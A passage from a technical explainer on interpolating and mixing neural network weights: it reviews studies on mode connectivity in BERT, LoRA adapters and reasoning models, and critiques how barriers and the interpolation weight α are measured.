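More elaborate methods can connect separately pretrained models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained small GPT-2 models, with about 30 or 50 million parameters, from random weights. They trained some with AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), and others with a newer optimizer called Muon. In an AdamW model, a few directions in each weight matrix are much stronger than the rest, while Muon spreads the strength more evenly.

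The researchers connected the two models with two straight segments instead of one. They first matched one model's neurons and internal rotations to the other's, much as Theus and colleagues had done. They then trained a third set of weights, *C*, as they would for a curved path, and used it as the point where the segments meet. For pairs of AdamW models trained on books, bending the path lowered the barrier from 0.34 to 0.05.

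A similar path between an AdamW model and a Muon model also kept the loss low. In one example, the models at the ends had losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and the models sampled along the path had losses of at most 3.55. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the stable rank of one weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end.

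The models in the middle of the path did relatively well on kinds of text they weren't trained on. For models trained on Wikipedia text and tested on stories, or vice versa, loss along part of the path fell below the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. This is a weaker result than beating both end models, because a loss below the weighted average can still be higher than the better end model's loss.

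The path also takes more compute than a mixture because the bend and the matching both need training. *C* is in effect a third trained model, so some of the gain may come from its extra training rather than from combining two optimizers. Giving one of the original models the same amount of extra training would be a useful control.

### New strategies or grades between old ones

A mixture can follow a rule that none of its ingredients follows. Suppose three linear models each classify an input by a single cue, *x*₁, *x*₂ or *x*₃. Each cue is +1 or −1 and matches the right label 80% of the time, independently of the others. Averaging the models' weights gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)/3, and the sign of this sum is a majority vote among the cues. The vote is right with probability

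0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

Voting is a new rule that beats all three originals, but it uses only the cues they already used. If all three models relied on word overlap, their average would too. Real networks are not linear, so this isn't a strict limit on them, but it suggests that a mixture of models from the syntax-unaware group would also be syntax-unaware.

For closely related language models, behavior seems to change gradually with the weights. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 36 mixtures of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna, a chatbot derived from the same family, by the probability each mixture assigns to a set of texts. Mixtures with similar weights are also close together on the resulting map of behavior. Some of this is unavoidable, because a network's scores are a continuous function of its weights. A smooth map therefore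 does not rule out a mixture that does something neither of the models it combines can do, such as beating both on shifted images.

*WaXup* (2026) averages the weights of language models to get more models, and more diverse ones, without more fine-tuning. It uses the averages as additional models for studying introspection, and models intermediate between existing ones may be enough for that. A developer who wants a different generalization strategy needs stronger evidence that averaging can produce one.

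HANS could help show whether a mixture of two BERT models is intermediate between them or does something new. One would score the mixture and both endpoint models separately on each of the 30 sentence templates. If every score for the mixture lies between those of the endpoints, the mixture is intermediate. If it gets passives right where both endpoints fail, without losing accuracy on entailing sentences, it probably does something new. A single HANS-LO score can't distinguish these cases, because a mixture could get a middling score by being somewhat better on every template or by following one endpoint on some templates and the other on the rest.

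### Choosing α

Since trying another value of α takes so little work, a developer may try many and keep the one that does best on the stress test. The winning score will then be too high, because it partly reflects luck with those particular examples. Kiss and colleagues measured this effect by scoring mixtures of image classifiers twice, once with α fixed beforehand using training data and once with the α that did best on the test set. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for networks 16 times the standard width.

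| Direction of the line | α fixed beforehand | α picked on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Toward another model, neurons matched | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Toward another model, neurons not matched | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| Toward random weights | 0.00 | +0.03 |

Picking α on the test set made even random weights look slightly helpful and turned a small loss into a small gain for the unmatched models. The gain for matched models is real, since it also appears with α fixed.

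The error can be much larger on a small stress test. Suppose nine mixtures all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the test has 500 examples. Each measured score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the nine sampling errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. Neighboring mixtures get many of the same examples wrong, which reduces the effect, but searching many lines increases it.

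The mixture at α = 0.5 already beats both endpoint models, so the main WiSE-FT result does not depend on such a choice. The paper also reports results for an "optimal" α, picked on the test data separately for each column. For the model in the table above, this adds 0.5 points to the average on shifted images and 1.1 points on ImageNet-A. These gains are best read as an upper limit on what a better choice of α could add.

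To tune α, a developer can split the stress test, using one part to choose α and the other to judge the result. HANS would be better split by template than at random, because sentences from one template are so similar that a random split would put near-copies in both parts. For example, the developer could choose α on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, and judge the mixture on conjunctions and passives. The developer would also be wise to check the constituent examples, where the syntax-unaware models do better, since an α that raises HANS-LO accuracy might lower accuracy there.

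If there are too few examples to split, α can be fixed in advance instead. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. That value worked well between CLIP and its fine-tuned copies, but between BERT models from different groups it would probably put the mixture near the top of the barrier.

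## Whether separate basins appear in larger generative models

Recent language models have billions of weights, far more than BERT, and write out their answers instead of only picking a label. A commenter in an online discussion asked whether these models also fall into basins that go with different generalization strategies, and whether such basins stay stable as models grow. The commenter thought the answer could matter a great deal. If small models' basins have counterparts in large ones, a developer could learn which strategies to look for from many small runs, rather than having to fine-tune many copies of the large model.

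No published study seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on a recent generative model. A direct repetition would fine-tune one model many times, changing only the seed, then group the copies by convexity gap and compare the groups on a diagnostic set. Kwok and colleagues found barriers between copies of OLMo-1B, but they compared the copies in pairs and used no diagnostic set.

The closest studies also differ from the BERT experiment in other ways. Most train LoRA adapters, so the pretrained weights never change. Some score generated answers, where one mistake can make a long solution wrong. Several vary the training data or method, so a barrier between two models may come from those differences rather than from chance.

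### Two seeds and two ways to mix adapters

A LoRA adapter adds a product of two small matrices to a pretrained weight matrix:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

At the start of training *A* is random and *B* is zero, so the adapter has no effect until *B* changes.

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained adapters for the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on solutions to math problems. When they changed only the seed, the two weight updates *BA* pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.36 depending on the learning rate. Yet they found no barrier between the two models, and the loss at the midpoint changed by only 0.004.

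Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, got the opposite result with Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned adapters independently on the same data and joined three of them with two straight lines. Training loss, averaged over eight repetitions on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, peaked in the middle of each line.

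The two studies mixed different things, which may explain the disagreement. Nikolich and colleagues mixed the products, α*B*₁*A*₁ + (1 − α)*B*₂*A*₂, which is the same as mixing the full weights of the two models. Dold and colleagues mixed *A* and *B* separately and then multiplied the results. At the midpoint this gives

¼(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁).

The last two terms each pair a factor from one adapter with a factor from the other, and these pairings did not occur in either training run. If they contribute nothing useful, the mixture has only half the average update. In an extreme case, one adapter has factors *B* and *A* and the other has −*B* and −*A*. The two models are identical, but averaging their factors gives zero, as in the toy network with two weights. A barrier found this way may therefore reflect only a symmetry of LoRA.

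The studies also used different tasks and learning rates, so this explanation needs a test. An easy one, which requires no new training, would be to interpolate between the matrix products of the adapters from Dold and colleagues.

The smooth line that Nikolich and colleagues found is weak evidence against separate basins. Even among the 100 BERT models trained on MNLI, only 12 × 88 = 1,056 of the 4,950 pairs combine models from different groups, so a single random pair would have a 79% chance of coming from the same group.

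Neither study tested whether its adapters followed different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Dold and colleagues tried to make models along a curved path more varied by forcing the points that shape the curve to have different directions in weight space. They dropped the idea because this separation did not strongly correlate with variety in the models' predictions. Comparing adapters' weights alone may therefore not reveal which ones behave differently.

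### Indirect evidence about scale

Larger models might become more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models pretrained with different seeds. The models' predictions grew similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, though faster in larger models and not at all in the smallest.

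Two models with similar average predictions may use different generalization strategies, because they can agree on nearly all ordinary text but disagree on the rare sentences where those strategies lead to different predictions. Yang and Park found that pretrained models with very similar outputs can generalize differently after fine-tuning.

A large model may also need to learn less during fine-tuning. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRA adapters for 18 language models, then replaced each adapter's output with its average, a vector that is the same for every input. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the models kept 85% of their gains from fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly activates abilities the pretrained model already has. The models kept less of their gains, 74%, when they had to learn an arbitrary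 rule such as a letter cipher.

If fine-tuning mainly selects an existing ability, models fine-tuned with different seeds may have less opportunity to learn different rules. But a pretrained model could contain both a word-overlap rule and a less superficial one, and the seed might still affect which one fine-tuning selects. Gröger and colleagues measured how much of the gain survived, which doesn't show whether the seed has this effect.

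### English adapters and adapters for other languages

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, used interpolation to study why skills learned in English carry over to other languages on some tasks but not others. For each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2-9B), they trained one adapter on English examples and another on examples translated into a target language, making three passes over 5,000 examples for each adapter. They then interpolated from the English adapter to the target-language adapter in steps of 0.1 and tested each mixture in the target language.

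All the adapters used the same random seed, so this experiment varies the training data but not the randomness in training. It measures accuracy, or F1 for question answering, instead of loss, so barrier height is the most that a mixture's score falls below the weighted average of the two endpoint scores.

On natural language inference and question answering, performance changed little along most lines between adapters. The English adapter and the mixtures did about as well in the target language as the adapter trained on that language. On mathematics, Lee and colleagues found no pair of adapters that met their standard for connectivity.

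The mathematics result covers far fewer cases. The researchers kept a combination of model and language only if training on the target language had improved on the original model, because otherwise the target-language adapter would be a poor standard of comparison. Only four of the 27 combinations met this condition, and none involved Gemma.

| Model and language | Accuracy of the English adapter | Shape of the line | Barrier height |
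|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, Bengali | 46.0% | Dips between the ends | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B, Thai | 69.6% | Dips between the ends | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bengali | 48.8% | Rises steadily | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swahili | 22.8% | Rises steadily | 0.162 |

Lee and colleagues call two adapters connected only if accuracy doesn't dip along the line between them and the English adapter matches the target-language one. They therefore count a steady rise in accuracy toward the target-language adapter as a disconnection. Such a rise shows that the English adapter is worse at Swahili math, which a direct comparison of the two adapters would also show. It doesn't show a barrier between two good models, because no mixture of the adapters is worse than the English one.

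Swahili nevertheless has the largest barrier height in the table, because barrier height is measured from the straight line between the two ends, and accuracy can stay below that line while rising all the way. For example, if the ends score 0.2 and 0.6 and the midpoint scores 0.25, the line is at 0.4 at the midpoint, so the barrier height is 0.15 even though accuracy never falls. Song and Zheng's definition compares the mixtures with the worse of the two ends, so it would give a barrier of zero here.

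The paper also treats steady rises inconsistently. There are slight rises for Swahili on inference and Thai on question answering. The main text places these adapters in a shared basin, but an appendix says the English adapter lies outside the target language's basin.

Noise may also inflate the measured barriers. The math test has 250 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the barrier height is based on the worst of nine mixtures. The two smallest barriers in the table are only about twice that standard error. In another experiment, with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average barrier over eight languages was 0.029, which could be mostly noise.

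Answer length may partly explain the contrast between mathematics and the other tasks. The researchers allowed 8 tokens for an inference label, 64 for an answer to a reading question and 512 for a math solution. Suppose that mixing two adapters raises the chance of a fatal error from 0.1% to 0.3% per token. A three-token answer would still be right 99% of the time, but the chance of getting a 200-token solution right would drop from 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% to 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%. The same small increase in the error rate would barely change accuracy on one task and sharply lower it on the other. Measuring the loss per token on correct solutions would help separate this effect from a real difference in the loss surface.

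### Repairing the connection with 500 examples

To find out what the English adapter lacked, Lee and colleagues retrained only the early, middle, or final third of its layers on 500 math examples in the target language. Retraining either the early or the middle third was enough to connect most pairs, judging by the shape of the accuracy curves. The exception was Qwen3-8B on Swahili, where accuracy still rose toward the target-language adapter, though less steeply. Retraining the final third helped least.

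The researchers interpret this using a common picture of multilingual models, in which early layers turn a sentence into a largely language-independent form, middle layers work on its meaning, and final layers turn the result back into words. On this view, the English adapter is worse at reading the problem and reasoning about it than at writing the answer. They caution that the picture comes from pretrained models and may not fully apply to adapters. The result also depends on how the layers are grouped, since retraining the early layers became less effective when the researchers included fewer of them.

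They also tried training without any math examples in the target language:

| Extra training of the English adapter | Average accuracy | Average barrier height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.102 |
| Early layers, on ordinary text in the target language | 45.6% | 0.086 |
| Middle layers, on English math | 47.8% | 0.084 |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.084 |

These changes are small given only four pairs and 250 questions, and most of the barrier remains. The accuracy gain from training the middle layers comes entirely from Qwen3-8B on Bengali, which rose from 48.8% to 57.2% while the other three pairs became slightly worse. The experiment with 500 target-language examples is more convincing, but it changes the English adapter's skill as well as its position. It shows that a little training on the right data can bring two adapters together, but it doesn't test whether two adapters trained on the same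 data with different seeds would need such a repair.

### Six ways to learn from the same solutions

Nikolich and colleagues held the data source fixed and varied the training method. A stronger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 math problems, and a program checked the final answers. Qwen3-4B then learned from these solutions in six ways, always with the same starting adapter. Among them were:

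- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the solutions, right or wrong.
- RFT imitates only the correct ones.
- RIFT weights each solution by whether it is correct, so it also learns from mistakes.
- Offline GRPO weights a solution by how it compares with the others for the same problem.
- DPO takes pairs of solutions and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one.

The sixth method, DFT, weights each token by the probability the model already gives it.

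SFT, RFT and RIFT changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. Offline GRPO was less similar, at about 0.74, and DPO's update was nearly perpendicular to theirs. The linear paths between SFT and offline GRPO and between offline GRPO and RIFT were smooth. The researchers report a sharp barrier between RIFT and DPO, and the same pattern for Llama-3.2-3B.

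The way loss was measured makes this barrier doubtful. The loss was based on the probability each mixture assigned to the correct final answer immediately after the problem, without any reasoning first. A model that has learned to write a long solution first will give a bare answer very little probability, even if it would eventually get the problem right. DPO's correct solutions to a harder test had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for the other style of solution. DPO's own loss on this measure was 8.64, or a probability of about 1 in 5,700 per token, while SFT's was 2.06, or about 1 in 8. Yet DPO solved more of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, 94.2% compared with 87.6% for SFT.

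Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on length but argue that interpolation destroys the solution anyway. Their figures for the RIFT–DPO line are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. The last is DPO's own loss, so the loss climbs toward a high end point rather than peaking between two low ones. If the figures are the losses halfway along the line, three quarters of the way and at the end, they show hardly any barrier. RIFT's own loss is 2.25, so the straight line between the end losses passes through 5.45 at the halfway point and 7.04 at three quarters. The reported loss is well below that line at the halfway point and 0.02 above it at three quarters.

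The line from SFT to offline GRPO also rises, from 2.06 to 4.93, but the researchers conclude that those two models share a basin. A fairer test of both lines would be to have the interpolated models generate full solutions and count the correct ones.

Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems before any of this training, so DPO scored high by roughly preserving the model's ability, which SFT reduced. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller and far fewer examples, and its update was about 13 times smaller than those of the SFT group. Moving along the line from RIFT to DPO therefore goes most of the way back to the original model. The comparison can't show whether the difference comes from DPO's method, its lower learning rate and smaller number of examples, or both.

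### A theorem about models from one checkpoint

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* interpolates between two published versions of a language model, one that answers quickly (Instruct) and one that reasons at length first (Thinking). It justifies this with the theorem mentioned earlier, that all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin.

Neyshabur and colleagues' results on image classifiers support the prediction that two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint will probably be connected. They don't prove that a shared checkpoint guarantees a connection for every task and training setting, and the BERT models already show that it doesn't. A claim that the Instruct and Thinking models are connected therefore needs its own evidence.

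The conclusion also depends on a tolerance ε, which the paper doesn't specify: no mixture's loss exceeds the higher of the two end models' losses by more than ε. This is false for the BERT models unless ε is large, and we would then learn little from it about whether mixtures work.

The paper's direct evidence of connectivity is that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Similarity this high is almost guaranteed when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose two fine-tuning runs each add an update 5% as large as the pretrained weights, and the updates are perpendicular to each other and to those weights. The cosine similarity between the two models' weights is then 1/(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.998, even though the similarity between the updates is 0.

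A small angle doesn't guarantee a small change in loss either. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared published models with their base models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine similarity between the base and instruction-tuned versions was at least 0.99 in every block of layers. But moving just the last block of the tuned model toward the base version raised the loss on Wikipedia text by up to 2.76.

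The regularity does hold for many recent models. Wang interpolated between the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and loss changed smoothly with no hump. Loss rose by 2.7 to 7.8 along the lines for Llama-3.2-1B and for the code and math versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. These rises may not be barriers, because Wang measured them from the tuned model's loss, and for Llama-3.2-1B loss was highest at the base end of the line. That end may not be the intact base model, since Wang interpolated the transformer blocks and may have left the tuned model's word embeddings and output layer in place.

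The code and math models do contradict another part of the theorem, the claim that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay close together. They come from the same base as the ordinary Qwen2.5 models but had much more training on specialized text, and their cosine similarity to that base is only about 0.5 to 0.75.

### What mixing fast and slow models achieves

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* tests the mixtures directly, so its experiments don't depend on the theorem. The table shows averages over five sets of math problems for the two versions of Qwen3-4B.

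| Share of the Thinking model | Accuracy | Answer length, relative to Thinking | Answers with explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 78.4% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

No mixture is less accurate than the weaker of the two original models, and the mixture with a share of 0.7 beats both while writing shorter answers than the Thinking model. The paper's own method chooses a share for each question, using more of the Thinking model for questions that seem hard. Its best version reached 91.6% accuracy with answers 71% as long as the Thinking model's.

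The results were less smooth for a second pair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the two models scored 43.3% and 20.0%, and their equal mixture scored 20.0%, nearly 12 points below their average. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, this barrier is larger than the barriers for three of their four math pairs. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the dip may be due to chance.

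For Qwen3-4B, the proportion of answers containing explicit reasoning (last column of the table) changes more sharply than accuracy, rising from none at a share of 0.3 to all at 0.7. Two models can therefore approach problems in visibly different ways and still have useful mixtures all along the line between them. A developer who checked only for drops in performance would miss the switch.
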